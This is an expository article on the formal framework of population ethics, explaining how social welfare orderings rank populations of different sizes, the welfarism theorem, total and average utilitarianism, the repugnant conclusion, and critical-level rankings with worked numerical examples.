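# Social welfare orderings over populations of different sizes: the formal framework of population ethics, and why it assumes completeness and transitivity

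## What does it mean to rank populations of different sizes?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy and welfare economics that deals with choices affecting how many people ever live and who they are. One of its main tools is the social welfare ordering, which ranks possible histories of the world from better to worse according to how well people's lives go in them. Economists have long used such rankings for a fixed group of people. Ranking histories is much harder when they contain different numbers of people, because one history then includes lives with no counterpart in the other.

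Ordinary policy decisions often raise such comparisons. *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2005) mentions spending on prenatal care and the design of aid to developing countries. *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation* (Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears 2022) cites the economist Angus Deaton's figures for China's Great Leap Forward of 1958–1961, in which around 35 million people starved to death and perhaps 40 million births never happened. Economists have methods for valuing the loss of the 35 million, though the details are disputed. Deciding whether the 40 million absent lives also count as a loss requires comparing a larger population with a smaller one.

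### Histories as lists of numbers

The *alternatives* to be ranked are complete possible histories of the world, past and future, including everyone who ever lives in them. Population size therefore means the number of people who ever live, not the number alive on a given date.

Each person in an alternative has a *utility*, a number for their lifetime well-being, or how well their whole life goes for them. The term has nothing to do with usefulness. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher Broome wishes economists had never used the word this way, since "good" and "wellbeing" were available and the borrowed term leads to mistakes, but the formal literature has kept it.

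Population ethics compares well-being over whole lives, although economists often measure welfare year by year. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) show why in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, using an example with two people and two periods. Yuriko has a well-being of 20 in each period, and Bruno has 5 in each period unless he dies after the first. If we consider only average well-being in the second period, Bruno's death is an improvement, because the average is 12.5 if he lives and 20 if he dies. Comparing lifetime well-being avoids this absurd conclusion, because Bruno exists in both histories and his life goes worse in the one where he dies early.

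The scale also needs a zero, which by convention marks a *neutral life*, one as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. Lives with positive utility are worth living and lives with negative utility are not. Because this definition compares two lives, it doesn't depend on whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never having existed. Blackorby and his coauthors think that question makes no sense, because a person who never exists cannot gain or lose anything. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it defensible either to hold or to deny that causing someone to exist can benefit that person (*Reasons and Persons*, 1984, appendix).

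A *utility vector* lists the utilities of everyone who ever lives in an alternative. The vector (10, 10) describes a history in which two people each have a very good life by the example's standard, and (7, 7, 7) describes one in which three people have somewhat less good lives. In general, we compare u = (u₁, …, uₙ) with v = (v₁, …, vₘ), and the subject is difficult because n and m can differ.

### "At least as good as"

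Rankings in this literature start from a single relation, R, where u R v means "u is at least as good as v". For example, (10, 10) R (9, 10), because one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Three further relations are defined in terms of R.

| Relation | Holds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| u P v: u is better than v | u R v, but not v R u | (10, 10) P (9, 10) |
| u I v: u and v are equally good | u R v and v R u | (8, 6) I (6, 8), if it does not matter who has which life |
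| u N v: u and v are unranked | neither u R v nor v R u | (12, 4) N (6, 8), for a judge who gives verdicts only when nobody loses |

In both I and N, neither vector is better, but a small improvement to one vector shows the difference. If (8, 6) and (6, 8) are exactly equally good, then raising the 8 in the first vector to 8.1 must make it better than the second. But if the 12 in (12, 4) is raised to 13, the cautious judge still can't rank that vector against (6, 8), because one person still does worse in it than in (6, 8).

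Three properties of R matter for everything that follows.

*Reflexivity*: every vector is at least as good as itself, so (10, 10) R (10, 10).

A relation is *complete* if, of any two vectors, at least one is at least as good as the other. A complete relation therefore ranks (12, 4) against (6, 8), though it may rank them as equally good.

*Transitivity* requires that if u R v and v R w, then u R w. For example, if (10, 10) R (9, 9) and (9, 9) R (8, 8), then (10, 10) R (8, 8).

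A relation with all three properties is an *ordering*. A *quasi-ordering* is reflexive and transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The cautious judge in the table applies the best-known quasi-ordering in economics, the Pareto ranking, under which one alternative is at least as good as another only if nobody is worse off in it.

Transitivity can look too obvious to need stating, but some natural rules violate it as soon as populations vary. Suppose, to avoid comparing existence with non-existence, that someone compares two histories only by the people who live in both. Kuruc and his coauthors give three histories that defeat this rule:

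| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | never exists |
| Y | 9 | never exists | 9 |
| Z | never exists | 11 | 0 |

Suppose we rank two populations by the wellbeing of the people who live in both. Only person 1 lives in both X and Y, and is better off in X, so X ranks above Y. Only person 3 lives in both Y and Z, and is better off in Y, so Y ranks above Z. But only person 2 lives in both Z and X, and is better off in Z, so Z ranks above X and the ranking is circular. Broome (1996) holds in *The Welfare Economics of Population* that "at least as good as" is transitive and reflexive as a matter of logic. If so, the circular rule does not describe betterness. Completeness is a separate assumption. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) adopt it in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* for the rankings they study, but acknowledge that other principles do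 without it.

"Better" here describes outcomes. Parfit's example is that it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not occurred, which criticises nobody's conduct. A ranking of histories by goodness does not by itself determine what anyone must do. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that a moral theory may forbid some ways of bringing about the best outcome, or permit people to give their own lives and projects extra weight, and still need a view about which outcomes are better. Ranking (7, 7, 7) above (10, 10) therefore does not imply that any couple ought to have another child.

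### Three kinds of comparison

Parfit classifies choices by whether all and only the same people would ever live in both outcomes and, if not, whether the same number of people would.

Leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later, may be a *same-people* choice. The child exists either way, and is worse off because of the glass. In Parfit's example of a *same-number* choice, a 14-year-old girl decides whether to have a child now or wait several years. If she waits, she will have a different child, with a better start in life. A couple deciding whether to have one more child face a *different-number* choice.

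Same-number choices already challenge the view that a worse outcome must be worse for somebody. The girl's first child has a life worth living and would not have existed had she waited, so her decision is not worse for that child. Parfit nonetheless judges that it would have been better to wait. He proposes that, if the same number of people would live in either outcome, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. If the earlier child's lifetime wellbeing would be 5 and the later child's 8, then (8) is better than (5), and the child's identity does not affect the ranking.

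The principle does not cover choices between populations of different sizes. Parfit observes that several deeper principles would each explain it, but that these conflict when applied to different-number choices. Twenty years later, in the *Postscript* (2004) to an anthology on the subject, he still saw some hope of "quarantining" the problem in different-number cases, so that scepticism about them need not spread to the rest of ethics.

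### Total and average utilitarianism

*Total utilitarianism* and *average utilitarianism* rank (10, 10) and (7, 7, 7) in opposite orders. Total utilitarianism, which many of the papers call classical utilitarianism, ranks vectors by the sum of utilities, so it puts the three-person history first, 21 to 20. Average utilitarianism ranks vectors by the sum divided by the number of people, so it puts the two-person history first, 10 to 7.

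The total and average rules always agree when the number of people is fixed, because dividing both totals by the same number cannot change which is larger. For example, (10, 10) has a total of 20 and an average of 10, while (12, 7) has a total of 19 and an average of 9.5, so both rules rank (10, 10) higher. A utilitarian who considers only fixed populations therefore has no need to choose between the rules, and no evidence from those cases for preferring either. More generally, Greaves notes that a ranking of same-sized populations leaves open a class of rankings across sizes, all of which agree whenever the populations are the same size.

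The approaches differ just as much when the existing people are unaffected. Adding one person with a utility of 4 to (10, 10) gives (10, 10, 4), which raises the total from 20 to 24 and lowers the average from 10 to 8. Under a third approach, which counts only the people who exist in both histories, there is no change.

Comparisons between populations of different sizes can also depend on where the zero of the scale is placed. Suppose the zero were 5 units higher, at a life that now scores 5. The example would then compare (5, 5) with (2, 2, 2), and the totals would be 10 and 6, which would reverse the total utilitarian ranking. The average utilitarian ranking would stay the same, since both averages would fall by 5. When the populations are the same size, the shift takes the same amount off both totals and changes neither ranking. Total utilitarianism therefore needs a definite account of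 which lives are neutral, but only because populations vary in size.

### The repugnant conclusion

On the total view, a larger population can make up for lower well-being without limit. This leads to what Parfit named the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with excellent lives, there is a much larger imaginable population that would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living".

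The formal literature usually works with a stronger statement. According to Blackorby and colleagues, a ranking implies the repugnant conclusion if, for every population size n, every positive utility ξ and every utility ε between 0 and ξ, there is a larger size m such that m people at ε are better than n people at ξ. Total utilitarianism satisfies this condition because the larger population's total, mε, exceeds nξ whenever m is greater than nξ/ε. At least 2,001 people at utility 0.01 are needed to outrank (10, 10), and just over a trillion people at utility 1 are needed to outrank ten billion at utility 100.

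A life barely above zero could contain great ecstasies that only just outweigh its agonies. Parfit asks his readers to picture something drabber, a life with very little happiness in it. Some reply that nobody will ever face such a choice, but he answers that only a shortage of resources prevents it. We can easily imagine one life barely worth living, or a great many of them, and if a principle gives the wrong answer in a case we can understand, that counts against it even if the case never arises.

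Average utilitarianism avoids this conclusion, since a population of lives at ε has an average of ε, however large it is. But it has the awkward consequence that a history with one person at 10.01 is better than one with a billion people at 10, because it gives no weight to the number of people.

How much the repugnant conclusion counts against a theory is still disputed, in part because the answer depends on how the conclusion is defined. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that each formal definition in use captures only some of the relevant cases. Under their broader definition, every candidate ordering in population economics implies some instance of a repugnant conclusion, so the conclusion would be a poor reason to reject total utilitarianism in particular.

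### Where the formal work came from

The method goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Earlier writers had mostly studied particular voting procedures. Arrow instead listed properties that a procedure for combining individual preferences might be expected to have, and asked which procedures have them. One of his requirements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, is that the result always be an ordering and never a cycle. Arrow took the population as given, and most later social choice theory did too.

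The problem of ranking populations of different sizes came from philosophy. Henry Sidgwick noticed in 1874 that the total view favours large populations with poorer lives, according to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, but Parfit's papers of 1976 and 1982 and his 1984 book made the implication famous. Parfit wanted a theory of beneficence that would handle different-number choices and avoid the repugnant conclusion, and he called it "Theory X". Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson credit him with bringing the axiomatic method into population ethics, because avoiding the repugnant conclusion became a condition that candidate rankings had to meet.

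In the same year as Parfit's book, the economists Blackorby and Donaldson applied social choice theory to the problem in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984). They stated it as a set of axioms and derived a class of rankings called critical-level generalized utilitarianism. These rankings compare populations of different sizes using a fixed level of utility at which adding a person makes a history neither better nor worse. Their later work with Walter Bossert led to the book *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics*, which covers the main families of rankings, including incomplete ones.

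## How does a ranking of histories become a ranking of lists of numbers?

A complete history of the world includes laws, languages, landscapes and particular people as well as utilities. Anyone who compares only lists of utilities, such as (10, 10) and (7, 7, 7), leaves out the rest and needs a reason to think it is irrelevant. *Welfarism* is the view that only the well-being of the people in a history affects how good it is. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) derives welfarism from three conditions.

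### Histories, people and profiles

The construction starts with a set X of alternatives. For each alternative x, N(x) is the set of people who ever live in it. Each possible person i has a utility function Uᵢ, and Uᵢ(x) measures how well i's life goes in x. If i never lives in x, Uᵢ(x) is undefined rather than zero. A *profile*, U, collects the utility functions of all possible people.

| Alternative | Ann | Bea | Cal | Press |
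|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 7 | never exists | free |
| y | 10 | 7 | never exists | censored |
| z | 10 | never exists | 7 | free |

A *social-evaluation functional* is a rule that assigns an ordering of the alternatives to each profile. Each profile represents a different supposition about how well people's lives go in the same alternatives.

### The welfarism theorem

*Unlimited domain* requires the rule to produce an ordering for every logically possible profile.

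Under *Pareto indifference*, two alternatives are equally good if the same people live in both and each person is equally well off in both. In the table, x and y are therefore equally good.

*Binary independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the rule to rank x and y the same way under any two profiles that agree on everyone's utility in x and in y. Utilities in other alternatives don't affect how x and y are ranked.

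According to the welfarism theorem, a rule with an unlimited domain satisfies Pareto indifference and binary independence exactly when it ranks alternatives by a single ordering R of utility vectors. That is, for every profile U and all alternatives x and y, x is at least as good as y if and only if U(x) R U(y). At this stage, each utility in a vector is still labelled with the person it belongs to.

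The proof is short when there are enough alternatives. Suppose x and y have the utility vectors u and v, respectively, under profile U, and two other alternatives, s and t, have the same vectors under profile V. Suppose also that the same people live in x as in s, and in y as in t. We need to show that x and y rank under U exactly as s and t rank under V.

1. Unlimited domain guarantees a profile W under which x and s both have u, while y and t both have v.
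2. By binary independence, x and y rank under W as they do under U.
3. By Pareto indifference, x and s are equally good under W, and so are y and t. By transitivity, s and t therefore rank under W as x and y do.
4. By binary independence again, s and t rank under V as they do under W.

The ranking therefore depends only on u and v. Step 3 requires transitivity, and the ordering of vectors is complete only because the rankings of alternatives are complete. The theorem assumes both properties, so it provides no independent support for them.

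Most of the ethical content is in Pareto indifference. In *In Defense of Welfarism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002) support it with a principle they take from Robert Goodin and call *minimal individual goodness*, under which one alternative can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Without this principle, they argue, we could recommend "empty gestures" that benefit nobody. Since nobody is better off in x than in y, or in y than in x, neither is better. If the ranking is complete, they must then be equally good. An incomplete ranking could satisfy Goodin's principle and leave x and y unranked, so anyone who gives up completeness needs another argument for Pareto indifference.

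The standard theorem holds facts such as press freedom fixed while utilities vary, so a critic might object that these facts never get a chance to affect the ranking. Blackorby and colleagues therefore add them to the profile, including both facts about society, such as whether the press is free, and facts about individuals, such as whether a person works hard. They also weaken binary independence, so that it applies only when two profiles agree on these facts as well as on utilities. Welfarism still follows, because unlimited domain allows alternatives with the same utilities to differ in every other respect, and Pareto indifference makes those alternatives equally good. A free press can still make a history better by improving people's lives.

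### One profile or many?

Using many profiles fits awkwardly with the idea that alternatives are complete histories. If a history includes how well everyone's life goes, changing Ann's utility gives us a different history, so there is only one profile. An alternative x can have different utilities under different profiles only if we treat x as a label rather than a complete history.

The reduction is easier with a single profile. For a fixed group of people, *Anonymous Single-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2004) needs only Pareto indifference. It defines u as at least as good as v when some history with utilities u is at least as good as some history with utilities v. Pareto indifference ensures that the choice of histories doesn't matter, and the new relation is reflexive, complete and transitive because the ranking of histories is.

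The result is also weaker because it covers only the utility vectors that occur in some history in the set. If no two histories have the same utilities, Pareto indifference rules nothing out, and a ranking of histories by their number of cathedrals would count as welfarist. The version with many profiles excludes such a ranking.

### Conditions on the ordering of vectors

Welfarism alone permits some strange orderings, including one that ranks more misery as better. Blackorby and his coauthors therefore impose further conditions on the ordering R. Rⁿ is the set of all utility vectors of length n.

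*Strong Pareto*: for every n and all u and v in Rⁿ, if uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every i, and uᵢ > vᵢ for at least one i, then u P v.

*Continuity* requires that, for every n and every u in Rⁿ, the sets {v ∈ Rⁿ : v R u} and {v ∈ Rⁿ : u R v} are closed. This means that if a sequence of vectors approaches v and every vector in the sequence is at least as good as u, then v is at least as good as u. Likewise, if u is at least as good as every vector in the sequence, then u is at least as good as v.

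*Anonymity*: for every n and all u and v in Rⁿ, if v lists the same utilities as u in a different order, then u I v.

Two rules that favour the worst off show what these conditions exclude. *Maximin* ranks vectors only by their lowest utility, so it ranks (1, 2) and (1, 100) as equally good. It satisfies continuity but violates strong Pareto. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest utility, so it ranks (1, 100) above (1, 2), as strong Pareto requires. But it also ranks (1.1, 2), (1.01, 2), (1.001, 2) and so on above (1, 100), because the worst-off person does slightly better in each. These vectors approach (1, 2), which leximin ranks below (1, 100), so leximin violates continuity.

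Strong Pareto has critics too, because a gain for one person can increase inequality. Blackorby and colleagues mention a weaker condition that avoids this objection: raising everyone from one common level of utility to a higher one is an improvement.

### Removing the names

Before we impose anonymity, we rank *named* utility vectors. A named vector (π, u) consists of a list π of n different people and a list u of their utilities. In the first table, x corresponds to ((Ann, Bea), (10, 7)) and z to ((Ann, Cal), (10, 7)).

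For named vectors, anonymity requires (π, u) to be exactly as good as (ρ, u) for any two lists π and ρ of n people. Replacing Bea with Cal makes no difference if Cal's life goes as well as Bea's would have gone. We can therefore drop the names and rank every alternative with a single ordering on the union of R¹, R², R³ and so on, which Blackorby and colleagues write as Ω.

Anonymity also gives an answer to the case of the 14-year-old girl, an instance of what Parfit called the *non-identity problem*, in which a choice determines who will exist. With utilities of 5 for the earlier child and 8 for the later one, and nobody else affected, we can compare the outcomes in two steps:

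- By anonymity, the earlier child at 5 is exactly as good as the later child at 5.
- By strong Pareto, the later child at 8 is better than the later child at 5.

By transitivity, having the later child with welfare 8 is better than having the earlier child with welfare 5. Parfit's verdict therefore follows without any claim that waiting is better for either child.

This verdict also limits the case for welfarism. If existence cannot be better or worse for a person, the outcome with the later child is better without being better for anybody, which violates Goodin's principle of minimal individual goodness. The principle therefore cannot apply in this form when the two outcomes contain different people. It supports Pareto indifference for a fixed group, but the step from (Ann, Bea) to (Ann, Cal) depends on anonymity.

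Anonymity needs careful wording, because some people think that characteristics such as hard work justify special consideration. The usual version exchanges people's utilities and leaves everything else about them unchanged. If person 1 works hard in every alternative, someone might defend giving person 1's utility double weight and reject the exchange as unfair. Blackorby and colleagues therefore use a version that exchanges utilities and personal characteristics together:

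| Alternative | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | utility 1, works hard | utility 0, does not |
| b | utility 0, works hard | utility 1, does not |
| c | utility 0, does not | utility 1, works hard |

Alternatives a and c are equally good by this version of anonymity, since the two people have changed places. By Pareto indifference, c and b are equally good, since each person's utility is the same in both. By transitivity, a and b are then equally good, so hard work makes no difference to the ranking. The argument depends on having an alternative like c, because if the set contains only a and b, we can favour the hard worker without violating either condition.

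### Why the utilities cover whole lives

The case of Yuriko and Bruno showed that average utilitarianism can favour an early death when we apply it to one period at a time. If we instead add up each person's utility over both periods, the vector is (40, 10) when Bruno lives through both and (40, 5) when he dies after the first. Strong Pareto then implies that his early death makes things worse.

The period-by-period calculation goes wrong because it treats a death as a reduction in population. As Blackorby and colleagues point out, it implies that we should painlessly kill anyone whose well-being is below average, as long as nobody else is affected. Counting whole lives avoids this because killing shortens a life without changing how many people ever live.

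Average utilitarianism has other problems even when we count whole lives. Thomas Hurka, in *Average Utilitarianisms* (1982), imagines that past lives contained an average of 100,000 units of happiness, and that a change in the climate will reduce the average for future lives to 90,000. If the aim is to maximise average happiness over all lives in history, people should stop having children and let humanity die out, even though their children would be very happy.

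A list of lifetime utilities omits when people live and for how long, although economists often give less weight to the well-being of people born later. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) argue against this discounting in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*. Suppose a life at utility 50 counts for more if it starts earlier. Then moving a person's birth to the earlier date ranks as an improvement. By continuity, it still does if that person also loses a little well-being, even though nobody else gains.

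Some people dispute the argument's assumption that the same person could have been born at a different time. Blackorby and colleagues reply that birth dates can vary at least a little, because pregnancies vary in length. Another reason for discounting is that, without it, the present generation might have to make enormous sacrifices for later ones. Blackorby and colleagues would instead rule out policies that cause unacceptable suffering now, without changing how future lives count in the ranking.

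### What the numbers must measure

Under welfarism, the ranking depends only on utilities, so it can be only as meaningful as the utility measurements. As the comparison of (10, 10) with (7, 7, 7) showed, moving the zero of the scale can reverse a total utilitarian ranking when the populations differ in size, but not when they are the same size.

With a fixed population, total utilitarianism works even if each person's scale has a different zero. Adding 100 to all of Ann's utilities adds 100 to the total in every history, so the ranking stays the same. The rule only needs a common unit, so that we can compare one person's gain with another's loss.

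An *information-invariance* condition requires the ranking to stay the same under specified changes of scale. One such condition allows any change from u to a + bu, where b is positive and a and b are the same for everyone. Like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit, this preserves comparisons of levels and differences but can move the zero. Blackorby and colleagues report that when population size varies, this condition and some other axioms together lead to average utilitarianism. One of these axioms requires rankings of populations of the same size not to depend on the utilities of unaffected people. Average utilitarianism satisfies the invariance condition because averages change in the same way as individual utilities, so their order stays the same.

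If we strengthen that axiom so that the ranking must also ignore whether unaffected people exist, no ordering satisfies all the conditions. The stronger axiom leads to a single fixed utility level at which adding a person makes a history neither better nor worse. Changing the utility scale would change this level, but the invariance condition requires the ranking to stay the same.

Blackorby and colleagues regard these consequences as undesirable, because a requirement about measurement should not settle ethical questions. They propose fixing the scale with two *norms*, kinds of life that must get the same number on everyone's scale. A neutral life gets 0 and an excellent life gets 1. Suppose Ann's original scale puts a neutral life at 20 and an excellent one at 120, while Bea's puts them at −3 and 1. A life at 70 on Ann's scale and a life at −1 on Bea's are both halfway between the norms,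 so each has a utility of 0.5.

Once we set both norms, every number is meaningful and we can compare different people's utilities, even if each person's original scale had its own zero and unit. We still have to make the difficult comparisons between people when we decide which lives are neutral and which are excellent for each person.

### Objections to welfarism

The economist Amartya Sen has an example in which welfarism seems to ignore something important. Blackorby and colleagues present it with these numbers:

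| | Poor person | Rich person |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 100 |
| Food goes from rich to poor | 70 | 80 |
| The poor person, a sadist, tortures the rich one | 70 | 80 |

The transfer of food raises both the total and the lowest utility, so it is an improvement under any welfarist ranking that does not favor inequality. Torture produces the same utilities, so by Pareto indifference it must be an equally large improvement. Sen concludes that we should reject Pareto indifference.

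Blackorby and his coauthors reply that the numbers are implausible. Torture does terrible and lasting harm, and a hungry person cannot live on the pleasure of inflicting it. A law that permitted torture would also affect many other people. They think we condemn torture because we know these facts, so our reaction is weak evidence about an imagined case in which they are false.

The same authors reject total utilitarianism because of an imaginary population that nobody expects to see, so they can't dismiss Sen's example merely because it is unrealistic. They have a better argument. If we accept the example's numbers, ranking the food transfer above torture means preferring an outcome that is better for nobody. If torture instead gave utilities of 71 and 81, someone who still preferred the transfer would be choosing an outcome that is worse for both people.

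Other objections concern what utility measures. Sen points out that people in desperate circumstances may learn "to desire little", so satisfied desires do not show that a life is going well. He also values *capabilities*, or what a person has the opportunity to do and be. Blackorby and his coauthors answer both points with a broader account of well-being, which could include health, liberty, accomplishment and close relationships, and give weight only to desires that are well informed and perhaps autonomous. This protects Pareto indifference, but whoever assigns the utilities must then settle much of the disagreement.

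Rights are harder to accommodate. Suppose that two friends each have the right to decide whether to see a violent film:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only person 1 goes | 2 | 3 |
| Only person 2 goes | 1 | 2 |
| Nobody goes | 3 | 1 |

Suppose each friend's own utility settles whether that friend should go. Then "only person 2 goes" is better than "nobody goes", which is better than "only person 1 goes". By transitivity, "only person 2 goes" is better than "only person 1 goes", although both friends are worse off when only person 2 goes.

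Blackorby and colleagues conclude that such rights cannot hold under every profile. We usually defend a right over private matters by saying that the choice mainly affects the person making it, but here each friend has a strong interest in what the other does. Restricting the rights in this way preserves transitivity and the Pareto principle, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks rights hold whatever their effects on well-being.

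### Existence and non-existence

The reduction gives no utility to people who never exist. If it gave them a utility of 0 instead, (10, 10) would become (10, 10, 0), and strong Pareto would make (10, 10, 4) better. A choice of notation would then settle one of the main disputes in population ethics.

Blackorby and colleagues reject this treatment because they hold that one alternative can be better for a person than another only if the person exists in both. Surviving an illness can be better for Ann than dying of it, because she exists in both cases. She may have a preference about a world in which she was never born, but in their view that world could not be better or worse for her. If she says she is glad to be alive, she cannot be reporting that she gained by coming into existence.

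Their argument bears on *Pareto plus*, a principle Richard Sikora proposed in 1978. According to this principle, adding a person with positive utility makes a history better if everyone else is unaffected. Blackorby and colleagues object that, as an extension of the Pareto principle, it seems to depend on the interests of people who do not exist.

The objection defeats one defence of Pareto plus but doesn't show that the principle is false. Someone could hold that an extra good life improves a history without benefiting the person who lives it. Blackorby and his coauthors already accept that (8) is better than (5) in the case of the two possible children, although it is better for neither child. Strong Pareto, continuity and anonymity apply only to comparisons between vectors of the same length, so they are consistent with ranking (10, 10, 4) above (10, 10), below it or equal to it.

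## How are populations of different sizes connected?

Strong Pareto, continuity and anonymity give an orderly ranking of one-person histories, another of two-person histories, and so on, but they don't connect these rankings.

If we rank populations of equal size by total utility, we can satisfy all three conditions by ranking every larger population above every smaller one, which makes (−100, −100, −100) better than (10, 10). We can also satisfy them by ranking every smaller population above every larger one, which makes (−100, −100) better than (10, 10, 10). Both rankings are complete and transitive. The conditions also allow us to rank two-person populations by total utility and three-person populations by a rule that gives priority to the worse off.

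### Critical levels

Blackorby and colleagues connect the separate rankings with one more axiom. In what follows, (u, c) is the vector u with one person added at utility c and everyone else's utility unchanged.

*Existence of critical levels*: for every u in Ω, there is a number c such that (u, c) I u.

The number c is the *critical level* of u. Under total utilitarianism it is always 0, because adding a person at 0 leaves the total unchanged. Under average utilitarianism it is the average utility of the existing population, so it is 10 for (10, 10) and 7 for (7, 7, 7).

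The axiom excludes both of the extreme rankings above, because one makes adding a person always better and the other makes it always worse, however good or bad that person's life is.

Given strong Pareto and transitivity, no vector can have two critical levels:

1. Suppose c and d are both critical levels of u, and c is higher than d.
2. By the definition of a critical level, (u, c) I u and u I (u, d).
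3. By transitivity, (u, c) I (u, d).
4. But strong Pareto implies (u, c) P (u, d), because the added person is better off and nobody is worse off. This contradicts step 3.

The same two assumptions imply that adding a person above the critical level makes a history better, and adding one below it makes a history worse. So if there is an interval of levels at which adding a person makes a history neither better nor worse, some pairs of histories must be unranked.

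### Padding the smaller population

With critical levels, we can turn any comparison between different sizes into a comparison between equal sizes. We add people at the critical level to the smaller population until the sizes match. Suppose the critical level is always 3 and we rank populations of equal size by total utility. To compare (10, 10) with (7, 7, 7):

1. (10, 10) I (10, 10, 3), because 3 is the critical level.
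2. (10, 10, 3) P (7, 7, 7), because the totals are 23 and 21.
3. By transitivity, (10, 10) P (7, 7, 7).

Without transitivity, we could accept the first two steps and still hold that (7, 7, 7) is better than (10, 10). Completeness guarantees that the two populations of equal size in step 2 can be ranked.

The result depends on both the critical level and the ranking of equal-sized populations. At a critical level of 1, (10, 10, 1) and (7, 7, 7) both total 21, so the two histories are equally good. At any lower level, (7, 7, 7) is better. If we keep the critical level at 3 but rank equal-sized populations with positive utilities by the product of their utilities, which favours the worse off, the three-person history is better, because the product is 343 for (7, 7, 7) and 300 for (10, 10, 3).

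When the sizes differ by more than one, we add people to the smaller population one at a time, each at the critical level for the population they join. Trannoy and Weymark (2007) point out in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism* that this level may change as the population grows. Suppose it is 3 for a population of two and 5 for a population of three. Then (10, 10) is as good as (10, 10, 3, 5), which has a total of 28 and so ties with (7, 7, 7, 7). If the level stayed at 3, the total would be only 26, and the four-person history would be better. Whether critical levels should be constant depends on whether people unaffected by a choice may be ignored.

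However, we can't assign critical levels to histories arbitrarily. Suppose the critical level is the lowest utility in the population, and we rank equal-sized populations by their totals. Since (10, 10) and (12, 8) have the same total, they are equally good. Padding gives (10, 10, 10) and (12, 8, 8), which transitivity requires to be equally good, but their totals are 30 and 28. If we rank by totals at each size, the critical level can therefore depend only on the number of people and their total utility.

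Padding also makes it possible to compare populations without deciding exactly how much priority to give the worse off. Trannoy and Weymark compare (5, 5, 10, 15, 25) with (−20, 0, 20, 40), using a critical level of 10. They add one person at 10 to the second population, then add up the utilities in each population, starting from the worst off:

| People counted, from the worst off | First population | Second population, padded |
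|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −20 |
| 2 | 10 | −20 |
| 3 | 20 | −10 |
| 4 | 35 | 10 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 |

The first population is ahead in every row, so, as Trannoy and Weymark prove, it is at least as good under every ranking that uses the critical level of 10 and adds up utilities after an increasing transformation that gives no extra weight to the better off. Comparing totals for four people before padding would have misled us, because the second population's total is 40 and the total for the first population's four worst-off members is 35. If the critical level is above 20, the padded population has the higher total but still has the worst-off person, so rankings of this kind that use that level disagree.

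### Representative utility

We can simplify the comparison further by replacing each population with an equally good one in which everyone has the same utility. The *representative utility* of an n-person utility vector u is the number v such that a population of n people who each have utility v is exactly as good as u.

Such a number always exists, given strong Pareto and continuity. If we give everyone the lowest utility in u, the result is no better than u, and if we give everyone the highest, it is no worse. As we raise the common utility from the lowest to the highest, continuity ensures that the result is exactly as good as u at some level. Strong Pareto ensures that there is only one such level.

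If we rank equal-sized populations by total utility, representative utility is just the average. *Generalized utilitarianism* instead adds up g(uᵢ), where g is a continuous, increasing function. In that case

v = g⁻¹((g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ)) / n).

For example, let g be the square root, and consider the utilities (16, 4). Their square roots are 4 and 2, with an average of 3, so the representative utility is 9. The average utility is 10, so under this ranking we could give up an average of one unit of utility per person to remove the inequality and end up with an equally good history.

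By transitivity, u is at least as good as w exactly when the uniform population that replaces u is at least as good as the one that replaces w. To rank populations, we therefore need to know only each one's size, n, and representative utility, v.

### Value functions and isovalue curves

A *value function* W gives each pair (n, v) a real number, so that better populations get higher numbers and equally good ones get the same number. For rankings that use total utility at each fixed size, v is the average, and Blackorby and colleagues give these examples:

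| Ranking | W(n, v) | Value of (10, 10) | Value of (7, 7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | nv | 20 | 21 |
| Average utilitarianism | v | 10 | 7 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, level c | n(v − c) | 14 if c = 3 | 12 if c = 3 |

The last row gives the same ranking as padding. The numbers can be meaningfully compared only within a row, and only their order matters, since doubling them all would leave the ranking unchanged.

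We can draw a value function as a set of *isovalue curves*. Put population size on the horizontal axis and representative utility on the vertical axis, then join all the points with the same value. Because population size is a whole number, each curve is really a row of dots. The following populations are all exactly as good as one person at utility 60:

| Population size | Total utilitarianism | Critical level of 30 | Average utilitarianism |
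|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 15 | 37.5 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 30.3 | 60 |

The total utilitarian curve falls towards the horizontal axis. It eventually drops below any positive utility, however small, which is how the repugnant conclusion appears on the graph. With a critical level of 30, the curve falls towards 30 but never reaches it. The average utilitarian curve is flat because adding people at the average utility does not change the average.

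We can also recover the critical level from two neighbouring points. Under the middle ranking, one person at 60 is as good as two people at 45. Two people at 45 have a total of 90, so adding a person at 90 − 60 = 30 to the first history leaves it exactly as good as before. The same calculation gives a critical level of 0 for total utilitarianism and 60 for average utilitarianism.

Both average and total utility seem to matter, and in 1999 the philosopher Carter proposed a value function that rises with each. Blackorby and colleagues show that if such a ranking has critical levels, some of them are negative. Suppose the population is one person at −10. Adding a person at 0 is an improvement, because the total stays at −10 and the average rises to −5. Adding a person at −10 makes things worse, because the average stays the same and the total falls to −20. The critical level is therefore between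 −10 and 0, and adding someone slightly above it counts as an improvement even though that person's life is not worth living.

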